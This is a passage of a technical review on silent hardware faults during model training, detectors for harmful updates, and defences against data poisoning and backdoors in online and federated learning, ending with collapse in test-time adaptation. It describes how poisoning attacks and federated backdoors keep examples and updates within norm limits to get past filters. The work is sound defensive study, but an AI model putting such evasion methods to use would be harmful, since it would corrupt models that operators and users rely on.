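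The small loss spikes from forward-pass faults disappeared immediately, and Altenbernd and colleagues could not distinguish them from ordinary training noise. They consider a sudden jump in the attention logits much stronger evidence of a fault, because the logits normally change smoothly and even an unusually large weight update would not produce values of that size. They do not treat a jump in the gradient norm as proof, since this also happens in healthy training. Only the measured distance from the twin's weights changed in every faulty run, including the many whose loss stayed normal.

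### Why clipping does not repair the gradient

All these runs clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1. Suppose that the correct gradient g has norm 2 and a fault adds an error e with norm 10¹⁹. Clipping divides the sum by its length:

(g + e)/‖g + e‖ ≈ e/10¹⁹ + g/10¹⁹

After clipping, the error term has length 1 and the correct gradient contributes only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Clipping prevents an enormous step, but the result points almost exactly in the direction of the error, so the information from the batch is lost.

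The optimizer then spreads the error over several steps. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by η·m/√v. In these experiments, each new gradient added 0.1 of its value to m and 0.001 of its square to v. If the clipped error's entry c for a weight is far larger than that weight's previous gradients, then m ≈ 0.1c and √v ≈ 0.032c. The c cancels, so the weight moves by about 3.2η, whereas a weight whose gradients are mostly random noise typically moves by about 0.2η. Since m shrinks by only 10% per step, the error moves the weight by about 32η in total. The inflated v then keeps that weight's ordinary steps too small for thousands of updates.

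Altenbernd and colleagues measured how faults in one backward-pass multiplication affected a 60-million-parameter model's loss on held-out text. After 1,000 steps, the loss was normally 4.30. The average was still 4.30 when faults occurred in one step in a thousand, but the loss rose to 4.77 when they occurred in one step in ten and to 7.38 when they occurred in every step. Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient could make v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, infinite. All later updates to the affected weights were then zero, and training stalled.

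Clipping also fails when the gradient norm is infinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum of squares overflows once the norm passes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which probably explains why the recorded norms stop near 10¹⁹ and then jump to infinity. The clipping factor becomes 1/∞ = 0, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the optimizer updates the weights using only its old average m. In a large run, the program adds up the gradients from all GPUs before clipping, so one faulty GPU could erase the gradients from thousands of others for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues trained on a single GPU and did not test this.

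### Detecting a harmful update and repeating it

Since harm depends on how far the weights move, Altenbernd and colleagues based their detector on the update that the optimizer is about to make, with the gradient norm as supporting evidence. It works as follows:

1. For each group of weights, compute the root mean square of Adam's proposed changes. R(t) is the largest of these values.
2. Compute the jump ΔR(t) = |R(t) − R(t−1)|, and let μ be the average jump during the warm-up phase at the start of training.
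3. Compute the rise in the unclipped gradient norm, ΔG(t) = max(0, ‖g(t)‖ − ‖g(t−1)‖).
4. Raise an alarm if ΔR(t) > μ/(α·√ΔG(t)), or if the gradient norm is infinite or undefined.

The constant α sets the sensitivity. At the chosen value of 0.05, a rise in the gradient norm from 2 to 3 requires a jump in R of more than 20μ. A rise from 2 to 102 requires only 2μ, while a rise of 0.01 requires 200μ.

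After an alarm, the program discards the update and repeats the step from the same weights with the same batch. This can repair the damage from a brief hardware fault, which will probably not recur in the same way. It also helps to identify the cause, because a bad batch produces the same gradient again. A false alarm adds only one extra step, whereas the K2 Team's automatic restart could discard up to 250 steps before the first flagged one.

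Altenbernd and colleagues tested values of α from 0.001 to 1. Higher values caught more faults but caused more unnecessary repetitions. At 0.05 they saw no false alarms in fault-free training. They compared final losses after 10,000 steps rather than relying mainly on the detector's hit rate, because many faults do no visible harm and missing those matters little. In these runs, faults started on average once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps.

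| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with detection and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The undetected faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, while detection slowed training by about 1%. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the faults were far more frequent than in real runs, occurred in the two multiplications where they did most damage, and were switched off during each repetition. A GPU with a persistent defect might fail again during the repetition.

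The detector would also miss a gradual change, because its rule compares each update only with the one before, and a rise spread over thousands of steps produces no large jump. Keeping the average μ fixed after warm-up stops corruption from slowly raising it, but does not solve this problem.

### What a check for impossible numbers misses

Many training programs already use a much simpler check, skipping the update if the loss is Inf or NaN. A computer stores Inf (infinity) when a result is too large for its format, and NaN ("not a number") when an operation is undefined, such as infinity minus infinity. When the program skips an update, it also halves the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero in low-precision formats.

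Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, tested this check in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 or 355 million parameters. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected over 6,000 resulting error patterns, and reproduced such patterns on one of the 16 GPUs in each run. The defects were permanent, but many became active only now and then. In 57–76% of runs, depending on the number format and model size, the final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.)

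When faults were rare, the loss spiked, but the check for non-finite values skipped the bad updates and training recovered. Frequent faults caused so many skipped updates that learning stalled and the loss rose. In other runs the numbers stayed finite, so the check had nothing to detect. Some of these runs settled at a higher loss. In others, the loss curve looked the same as in the fault-free run, but the weights moved steadily away from that run's weights.

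The number format strongly affected how visible the damage was. With the 16-bit format FP16, 16.7% of the smaller model's runs crashed, and another 11.0% finished with a perplexity more than 1% off. About 15% of runs had a NaN or Inf loss, and roughly 60% of those finished with a raised perplexity. By subtraction, about 2% of all FP16 runs finished with a changed perplexity but never had a NaN or Inf loss. With the 8-bit format FP8, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its surviving runs vary least, but given how many crashed, its advantage for an operator is that failures are easy to see.

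A model whose perplexity is within 1% of normal can still be damaged. A 1% difference in perplexity corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.01, which is less than one unit of the K2 Team's z-score. Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger models on reading comprehension and pronoun resolution, and those whose loss had recovered or looked normal still scored lower than the fault-free ones.

### Small spikes with lasting effects

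The height of a loss spike does not reliably indicate how much lasting damage a fault causes. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of one component at a time in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters, and recorded both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Faults in many forward-pass components produced a high peak that later training mostly removed. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that a model multiplies to obtain its attention logits, caused only small immediate changes but left the largest final ones. Attention converts the logits into proportions that add up to 1, which dampens extreme values in the output, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens, and the resulting errors enter later weight updates.

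Experiments have given conflicting results about which faults are most dangerous. Altenbernd and colleagues found that forward-pass faults had little effect on the final loss, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most harmful and saw little damage from faults in the weight gradients. Part of the difference may come from the number of GPUs. Averaging across 16 GPUs reduces an error in one GPU's weight gradient to a sixteenth, while a single-GPU run has no such reduction. But averaging is not enough when the error is very large, since a gradient of norm 10¹⁹ would still have a norm of about 6 × 10¹⁷ afterwards. The number of corrupted values also varied widely between the experiments.

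Xia and colleagues compared several detectors on the same faults in two larger models. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained from random weights. Each figure is the difference in final training loss from a fault-free run. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. In the smaller models, the final losses of repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005.

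| Protection | 10 numbers | 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.017 | Training failed |
| Loss-spike detector | +0.017 | +0.115 |
| NaN/Inf check | +0.017 | +0.118 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' update rule | +0.011 | +0.005 |
| Xia and colleagues' system | −0.00004 | +0.0006 |

The loss-spike detector and the NaN/Inf check prevented total failure under heavy corruption but did not help against the sparse faults. With the update rule, 10 corrupted numbers did more lasting damage than 100,000, presumably because small errors rarely cause a jump large enough to trigger a repetition. The rule also slowed training by 12% in this test, compared with the 1% its developers measured. Xia and colleagues compared these methods with their own system, so an independent test would be valuable.

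The system computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other forward-pass components, it compares across GPUs how much the signals grow from layer to layer, since all GPUs hold the same weights. In the Llama model, these checks together caught 43% of forward-pass faults that corrupted 10 numbers and 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps across the two models.

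For the backward pass, the system makes faults less harmful instead of detecting them. The exponent of a small gradient such as 2⁻¹⁵ is stored as 01110000, and flipping any of its zeros to a one makes the number larger. The system multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. This scales the example gradient to 1 during the pass, with its exponent stored as 01111111. Flipping any of the last seven exponent bits then shrinks the gradient, while flipping the first makes it infinite, which is easy to detect. Against the sparse faults, scaling alone reduced the difference in final loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. Under heavy corruption, scaling failed without the other two protections.

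### Real faulty machines

Simulated faults may differ from real ones, so Ma, Pei and colleagues tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent data corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). They paired each with a healthy machine that ran the same computation. Some values inside the network were wrong by a factor of more than 100. But when both machines started each step with the same weights, the largest error in the overall gradient was only 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. An error of that size at right angles to the correct gradient would change the norm by about 0.1%, far too little to trigger an alarm on the norm.

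During pre-training, the losses on the faulty machines were nearly identical to those on healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. On one faulty machine, the weights matched those of its healthy counterpart exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also reports a strong correlation between a fault's impact and the stability of training, based on real faulty hardware.

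Distance from a twin therefore proves that something went wrong but does not measure the harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than another healthy model's did after training on the same data in a different order. The exception was a machine whose loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task. Its model's accuracy fell from about 91% to zero.

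Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents at ByteDance. Only three led to a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so an operator watching only for such failures would have missed the other 15.

### The cost of an identical run

In an experiment, comparing a training run with an identical twin run is about as strong as a check can be. Healthy twins match to the last bit, so the operator needs no threshold or estimate of normal variation. Any mismatch reveals a fault at the step where the fault first changes a number. Training must be deterministic, because ordinary rounding differences would make healthy twins diverge too. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance removed these differences while keeping the time per step within 0.01% of usual.

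Continuing the second run throughout training doubles the computation. For runs that split each batch among many copies of the model, Ma and colleagues suggest adding just one extra copy, which would repeat the work of a different regular copy at each step and compare gradients. With 100 regular copies, this adds about 1% to the computation but checks each copy only once in 100 steps on average. A fault that is active in 1% of steps would go unnoticed for about 10,000 steps on average, and by then it would have damaged every copy's weights.

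Repeating the work only after something looks wrong takes even less computing, but real faults do not always recur. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from one checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked in several others at different steps. Among the defective GPUs they studied, the share of exact replays that reproduced an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. For a fault that appears at a rate of one in 10,000, they estimate that finding the GPU by ordinary replay would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run. Their system speeds up the search by giving two halves of the cluster the same batch and comparing results at a few points between layers. This adds about 3% to the running time, but half of the cluster does duplicate work during the search.

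Lei and colleagues' ByteDance detector avoids most of the duplication by using calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The detector stores a short fingerprint of each result and compares the two. It also checks a sample of other matrix multiplications by comparing sums that should be equal, and repeats only the suspicious ones. The whole system slowed production training by 0.86%. Other tests found one faulty GPU that the detector had missed because the error lay outside the parts of the model it covered.

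None of these comparisons can detect poisoned data. Two identical runs that receive the same flipped labels or dishonest votes will compute the same gradients and reach the same weights, so their agreement shows only that the hardware did the arithmetic correctly.

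## Rejecting examples and updates that are too large

To find poisoning, an operator has to examine the data or their effect on the weights. Checking size takes the least computation. A learner can reject an example whose input vector is unusually long, shorten the gradient that the example produces, or limit the weight change that a participant in federated learning contributes. These measures assume that an example or update must change the weights a lot to do much damage.

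Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) proved in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* that, for the online update rule, limiting the length of the inputs slows an attacker but never stops one. A filter can stop an attacker only if it also restricts the direction in which examples push the weights.

### Four filters for single examples

The learner in this study is a logistic regression classifier that updates once on each example (x, y) as it arrives, with labels y of +1 and −1. A filter checks each example first, and the learner ignores those that fail. Wang and colleagues analyse four filters:

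- The norm filter accepts an example if ‖x‖ ≤ R, for a fixed limit R.
- The labelling oracle lets outsiders submit inputs but not labels. A trusted person or program g labels each input, so an accepted example satisfies y = g(x) as well as ‖x‖ ≤ R.
- The distance-to-centroid filter compares an input with the mean input of its class, μ₊ or μ₋, and accepts it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ.
- The slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two class means. It accepts an example if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ.

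The last two filters also keep the limit R. Their class means come from clean examples that the attacker cannot alter, so the means stay fixed. Filters that learn their thresholds from the incoming stream have their own weaknesses, which a later section covers.

In the semi-online setting, the attacker knows the whole clean stream in advance, can insert up to K examples at any position, and wants the final weights to be close to a target θ*. In the fully-online setting, the attacker knows only the stream so far, can insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and wants the model to do badly on clean examples throughout. In both settings, the attacker knows the filter and its thresholds and inserts only examples that pass.

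### What decides between fast, slow and impossible

For the norm filter, the theorem says that the attacker can always bring the final weights within a distance ε of a target of length λ if

K > C·log(λ/ε)

where C depends on R and the learning rate η. The logarithm makes this fast. Each poisoned example can close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so getting ten times closer always costs about the same number of examples.

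The proof gives a formula for that fraction. Suppose that η is 0.01, the clean model has length 1 and the target is its opposite, at a distance of 2. To cut the distance to a tenth of its starting value, the attacker needs about 855 poisoned examples when R = 2 and about 4,850 when R = 0.2. Making the filter ten times as strict therefore increases the number of poisoned examples needed less than sixfold, and the stricter filter also discards every clean example longer than 0.2.

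The same result implies that clipping each example's gradient cannot rule out the attack either. In logistic regression, the gradient of one example is never longer than its input, so clipping at 1 does not change the gradient of any example that passes a norm filter with R = 1.

The other filters can do better because of how updates add up. An accepted example changes the weights by a positive multiple of the vector yx, and the total change is the sum of all these pushes. Wang and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

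- Poisoning is fast if the accepted vectors yx include all sufficiently short ones that point from the clean model straight towards the target. The attacker then needs only about C·log(λ/ε) examples, as with the norm filter.
- Poisoning is impossible if all accepted vectors yx lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction from the initial weights to the target. No sum of such pushes can produce the required change, whatever K is.
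- In the remaining cases, poisoning may be fast, slow or impossible, depending on the details of the filter.

The attack can be slow even when the attacker only wants to raise a single weight from 0.5 to 1, with η = 1. If the filter accepts every input up to length 10, one example is enough. If it accepts only inputs of length exactly 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it accepts only inputs of length 20, at least 551. The model already classifies such long inputs with near certainty, so their gradients are tiny. A filter that rejected short inputs would hinder this attacker far more than one that rejected long inputs.

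"Impossible" here also means only that the attacker can't make the weight exactly 1. If the filter accepts only inputs of length 2.5, the first poisoned example takes the weight to 1.058, and any further ones raise it more. An error of 6% would hardly matter to someone who wants to damage the model.

### How the slab filter blocks a reversal

Suppose, for example, that inputs have two coordinates and the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The slab score of a positive example is then 4·|x₁ − 2|. With τ = 4, the filter accepts positive examples with x₁ between 1 and 3 and negative ones with x₁ between −3 and −1. Every accepted example raises the first weight, so an attacker cannot make that weight negative and so reverse the classifier, however many examples they send.

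This protection ends once the accepted range for either class includes the origin, which happens here when τ exceeds 8. A positive example with a slightly negative x₁ then passes the filter and lowers the weight. The distance-to-centroid filter similarly allows fast poisoning once τ exceeds the length of the shorter class mean, which is 2 in this example.

However, the slab filter ignores x₂. An accepted example can have any x₂ that the overall limit R permits, so an attacker can still push the second weight up or down. The proof covers only attempts to move the weights against the direction that separates the classes. It does not cover damage in other directions, such as a backdoor tied to an unusual feature, and Wang and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

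The labelling oracle g can also prevent a reversal. If a plane through the origin separates the classes and g labels every input correctly, all accepted examples push the weights towards the correct side. This protection depends on g labelling the inputs that matter correctly, which is doubtful when g is an automatic tool.

### Tests on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested all the filters except the labelling oracle, because they had no suitable labelling functions for it. In the semi-online tests, the learner made one pass through the clean examples, and the attacker could add a fixed number of poisoned ones.

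| Task | Coordinates per input | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 9 | 400 | 80 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), positive or negative | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 1 or 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), bag or sandal | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |

The target was always the exact opposite of the clean model, so a cosine near 1 between the final weights and the target meant that the attack had succeeded, and −1 meant that it had failed. With loose thresholds, the attacks designed for online learning reached a cosine close to 1 in most cases. An attack designed for fixed datasets did poorly because it ignored the order of the examples.

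The norm filter was the weakest, as the theorem predicts. The slab filter withstood every attack at thresholds that still let through 70–80% of the clean examples. The choice of target helped, because the attacks tried to reverse the classifier completely, which is the change the slab filter blocks best.

Some attacks failed at strict thresholds, even though fast poisoning is possible there according to the theorem. C is large at these thresholds, and the attacker ran out of examples. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 or 0.05 to 1, the attacks succeeded there too. Raising the learning rate so that a model adapts quickly to new data therefore also makes it quicker to poison.

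### When clean data can repair the damage

In the fully-online setting, clean examples keep arriving and pull the weights back. Two artificial problems show how much this effect depends on the task. In both, the learner uses a norm filter with R = 1 and a learning rate of 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the first problem, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Each clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, the input has 10,000 coordinates, only one of which is nonzero, so each clean example teaches the model about a single weight. A poisoned example of the same length can affect many weights at once. The attacker can, with probability above 99%, make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

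The real datasets followed this pattern. The streams had 400 examples for breast cancer and 1,000 for the other tasks, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the positions. The breast cancer classifier made the fewest errors and the film-review classifier the most. With weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on the film reviews than there were poisoned examples. The slab filter had the lowest error rate on every task, and its error rate stayed low when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream. The distance-to-centroid filter beat the norm filter on three of the four tasks but not on the film reviews.

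### The cost of discarding clean examples

Making a filter stricter can increase the error rate. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of the clean examples passed, and error rates were mostly lowest at 70% or 90%. Below 70%, the classifier learned too slowly from the clean data that remained.

Strict filters also concentrate any poison that passes them. If 10% of the stream is poisoned and all the poisoned examples pass, a filter that keeps 90% of the clean examples leaves the learner with data that is 11% poisoned. A filter that keeps 70% of the clean examples raises this to 14%, and one that keeps 30% raises it to 27%.

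The number of rejected examples makes a poor alarm for the same reason. On a clean stream, a filter set to keep 90% of examples rejects 10%. If a tenth of the stream consists of poisoned examples designed to pass the filter, it rejects only 9%. Watching for a rise in the rejection rate would therefore catch careless attackers and faulty sensors but miss this attack.

Real concept drift raises the rejection rate sharply. If the correct labels in the two-coordinate example swapped, a typical positive input would be (−2, 0), with a slab score of 16. The filter would reject nearly all correctly labelled data, and the learner would keep its outdated weights. An operator would notice the rejections but would need other evidence, such as newly checked labels, to decide whether to replace the class means.

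### Gradient shaping

Filtering inputs requires a sensible way to measure the distance between them, which is harder to define for a neural network than for a linear classifier. Hong and colleagues worked with gradients instead. In their clothing experiments, the gradients of most poisoned examples had differed in length and direction from those of clean examples.

The angle between poisoned and clean gradients depended on the attack. For the coats laid over dresses, the cosine similarity between the average poisoned and average clean gradients approached −1 during retraining as the coat became more dominant. For the white squares it ended near 0, because the network could learn the square without losing much of what it had already learned. An alarm for opposing gradients would therefore work better against attacks on overall accuracy than against backdoors.

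Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any defence that reduces the differences in both length and direction between poisoned and clean gradients. They tested the idea with DP-SGD, a training method designed to stop models from revealing private training data. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example and then adds random noise, which makes several poisoned examples less likely to push the model in the same direction. The settings that worked against poisoning often gave no meaningful privacy.

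Clipping made poisoned gradients smaller relative to clean ones in some attacks but not in others. With random label flips and a limit of 4.0, the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient norms fell from 2.5 to 2.2, and the damage fell too. In the stronger attack on accuracy, which clipping failed to stop, the ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.6. The data in that attack was highly unrealistic because all 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of three images. A search for duplicates would have exposed them.

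Clipping worked better against a single poisoned example intended to make the model misclassify one chosen input. On records of customers' purchases, a limit of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a limit of 1.0 reduced the success rate to about 1%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a limit of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise left the success rate about the same and, surprisingly, reduced the loss of accuracy to 15%.

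An attacker with several poisoned examples can get around the clipping limit, because clipped gradients still add up. When Hong and colleagues allowed multiple poisoned examples on the purchase data, the attack succeeded in at least about 95% of cases at every clipping limit. Lowering the limit from 8.0 to 0.1 only raised the average number of examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding strong noise reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the number needed to 27.5, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy.

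Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to the noise's fixed strength. As a model learns, its clean gradients shrink while the noise stays the same, until the noise obscures most of the useful signal. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient norm of the previous pass through the data, but did not test this. For a model that keeps learning after deployment, clean gradients are usually small already, so fixed noise would impair learning from the start.

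An operator can add DP-SGD's clipping and noise after a model has been trained normally. When Hong and colleagues did this while updating a purchase classifier, single-example attacks succeeded in 18% of cases instead of 47%. Using the protection only during initial training worked about as well, with 17% of these attacks succeeding. When attacks used several poisoned examples, protection during the update reduced the success rate from 100% to 62%, but protection only during initial training left it at 100%.

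Clipping limits the size of each step but cannot ensure that the model remains safe to update. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* with a CIFAR-10 simulation that used gradient clipping. Accuracy stayed near 82% through a preparatory phase, then fell to about 28% after one further update.

### Limits on updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server normally sees only one weight change Δ from each participant, or client, and not the examples or their individual gradients. To change the average substantially in a single round, a client must send a very large Δ. The server can prevent this by clipping each Δ to a maximum length M, as in gradient clipping. With n equally weighted clients, one malicious client can then move the shared model by at most M/n per round.

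*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this limit on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from the same writers, which helped to undo the damage. The attacker knew the limit M and kept every update within it, so rejecting oversized updates would have worked no better than shortening them.

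In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. With one malicious client in every round, or 3.3% of all clients, a norm limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. That limit allowed the malicious client to move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor by itself, but adding a little random noise to the weights helped. Even without a strict limit, the attacks became less effective once fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious.

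So the difference between a limit that worked and one that failed was small. The right limit may also depend on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on text and found that, with a limit of 10, the backdoors still worked in 60–70% of cases on Reddit comments. On Sentiment140, a collection of short messages labelled by mood, they worked in 43% of cases with a limit of 15, and adding noise lowered this to about 35%. Sun and colleagues give no general method for choosing the limit or the noise.

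Monitoring these norms can conflict with privacy. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates, so the server cannot tell which client sent a large one. Sun and colleagues note that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit, but that doing this efficiently is still a research problem. Such proofs would show only that every update was within the limit, so the server still could not identify clients that repeatedly come close to it.

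### How many clients an attacker controls

Researchers often test federated defences with 20–50% malicious clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider this unrealistic for large services. To control a quarter of the installations of Google's Gboard keyboard, an attacker would need about 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker could control the training data on at most 0.1% of devices, or the updates on at most 0.01%. The limit for updates is lower because altering them requires breaking into each device.

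They studied attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. Even when 1% of the clients were malicious, limiting the norm of updates kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6% with or without the limit. With plain averaging, malicious updates from just 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on purchase data.

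Much of the safety comes from the server rarely picking a malicious client. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about 5% of rounds include one. Honest clients can repair the damage in the other rounds. The attacker gains more from a long run, since about 240 of 5,000 rounds would include a malicious client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran such a test with malicious updates from 0.1% of clients over 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with the norm limit and did not fall with two more elaborate methods, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum averages only updates that lie close to many others, and the trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight. Both compare clients' updates with each other, so they can exclude an unusual update even if its norm is no larger than the rest. However, they need more computation,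 and with 10% malicious clients the trimmed mean did worse than the norm limit on one dataset.

These results may be too optimistic for a model in constant use. Except in the long test, Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reached at any time with and without the attack. This measure would miss the damage if a model reached its normal peak and then deteriorated, although its users would have received the worse versions. The estimates also assume that the service keeps out fake accounts. Where anyone can open thousands of accounts cheaply, an attacker's share could be far above 0.1%.

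A small loss of accuracy can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78–82% under attack. Its operator has never seen it reach 85% and may assume that 78–82% is the best the data allow.

### Adding direction and history

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assembled a common benchmark for federated learning because most researchers had tested their defences separately, against a few attacks each. It covers 2,040 settings, combining 15 attacks, 17 defences (including norm clipping), two image datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients. Several of the attacks keep their updates within the normal range of sizes, and one sends only updates that closely resemble an honest client's, so a defence cannot identify these attacks by size alone.

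Some defences in the benchmark therefore combine size with other information. SignGuard first rejects updates that are much longer or much shorter than the median update of the round. It then groups the rest by how many of their entries are positive, negative or zero, and keeps the largest group. This check needs no fixed limit, but it assumes that most clients in the round are honest.

FLTrust instead compares each client's update with one that the server computes by training on its own small, clean dataset. An update at an angle of 60 degrees to the server's gets a weight of cos 60° = 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets a weight of zero. The server also rescales all updates to the length of its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a longer one. However, the server's data must cover what the model is supposed to learn. If the clients' data change and the server's do not, honest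 clients' updates may point away from the server's and lose their influence.

Centred clipping follows change more easily. It takes the previous round's combined update v as its reference and clips each client's difference from v:

v_new = v + average of (Δ − v)·min(1, τ/‖Δ − v‖)

Zhang and colleagues list it as a defence against attackers who coordinate small pushes over many rounds. An update of ordinary length that points the opposite way from v is far from v, so the server shortens its contribution. A plain norm limit would leave that update unchanged. However, the reference v comes from earlier client updates. If 10% of the clients are malicious, they can shift v by up to 0.1τ per round, and only the honest clients' updates move it back.

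## Image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled data

Norm filters and update limits work on labelled examples or on updates from many clients. A deployed image classifier usually receives only unlabelled images, and fog, a dirty lens or a failing sensor can make them look unlike its training data. In test-time adaptation, the classifier learns from each incoming batch of these images, most often by making its own predictions more confident. The loss then measures only how unsure the classifier is, so corruption that makes it confidently wrong can appear as an unusually low loss instead of a spike.

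### Entropy and collapse

If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the loss for that picture is the entropy

H = −Σ p_c·log p_c

With 1,000 classes, the entropy H is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 when all classes are equally probable and 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1. Tent, a 2021 method that many later methods build on, lowers H with one gradient step per batch. It changes only the settings that scale and shift signals in the network's normalization layers, which keep signals in a standard range.

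The derivative of H with respect to the score of class k is −p_k·(log p_k + H). A gradient step on the scores to reduce H would raise the score of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lower the others. Suppose the model assigns a blurred photo of a cat a 60% probability of "dog" and a 40% probability of "cat". Then e^(−H) is 0.51, so the step makes "dog" more probable.

This works as long as the leading guess is usually right. When it is often wrong, errors can reinforce each other until the model assigns every picture to one class, which researchers call collapse. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, accuracy is then 0.1%, while the entropy is close to 0. More of the same training cannot repair the model, because the derivative is 0 for every class once one class has probability 1.

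*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied collapse on ImageNet-C, a dataset of test photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the gradient norm jumped as the predictions began to converge on one class, then fell almost to zero. At the middle level of severity, the norm stayed in a stable range and the model kept working. A monitor for high gradient norms would have to catch the brief jump, because afterwards both the loss and the gradient look stable.

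Clipping gradients to a maximum norm of 1.0 did not stop the model from collapsing. A limit of 0.1 made adaptation stable, but accuracy was only slightly higher than without adaptation.

The type of normalization also matters. Batch normalization rescales signals using the mean and variance of the batch, which are poor estimates when the batch is small or contains mostly one class. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent with batch normalization on one picture at a time, accuracy was 0.1% or 0.2% on every distortion. They therefore built their method for networks that normalize each picture separately.

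### The filter and the low-loss alarm in SAR

The method, SAR, tries to prevent collapse before its alarm is needed. It still classifies pictures whose entropy exceeds 0.4·log 1,000 ≈ 2.76 but does not learn from them, which excludes many of the pictures with large, noisy gradients. In one test it learned from 12,710 of 50,000 pictures. SAR filters by entropy because no single limit on the gradient norm suits every model and distortion, whereas entropy always lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes.

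Some of the remaining pictures still have large gradients. To make the model less sensitive to them, SAR temporarily moves the adapted settings by a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original settings. This favours settings where a small change has little effect on the entropy.

The alarm uses a moving average m of the entropy at the shifted settings:

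m(t) = 0.9·m(t−1) + 0.1·H(t)

When m falls below 0.2, SAR restores the adapted settings to their starting values. A prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another has an entropy of about 0.2, so SAR resets only when the model's predictions are nearly certain on average. If m were 1 and the entropy then dropped to 0, SAR would reset after 16 updates.

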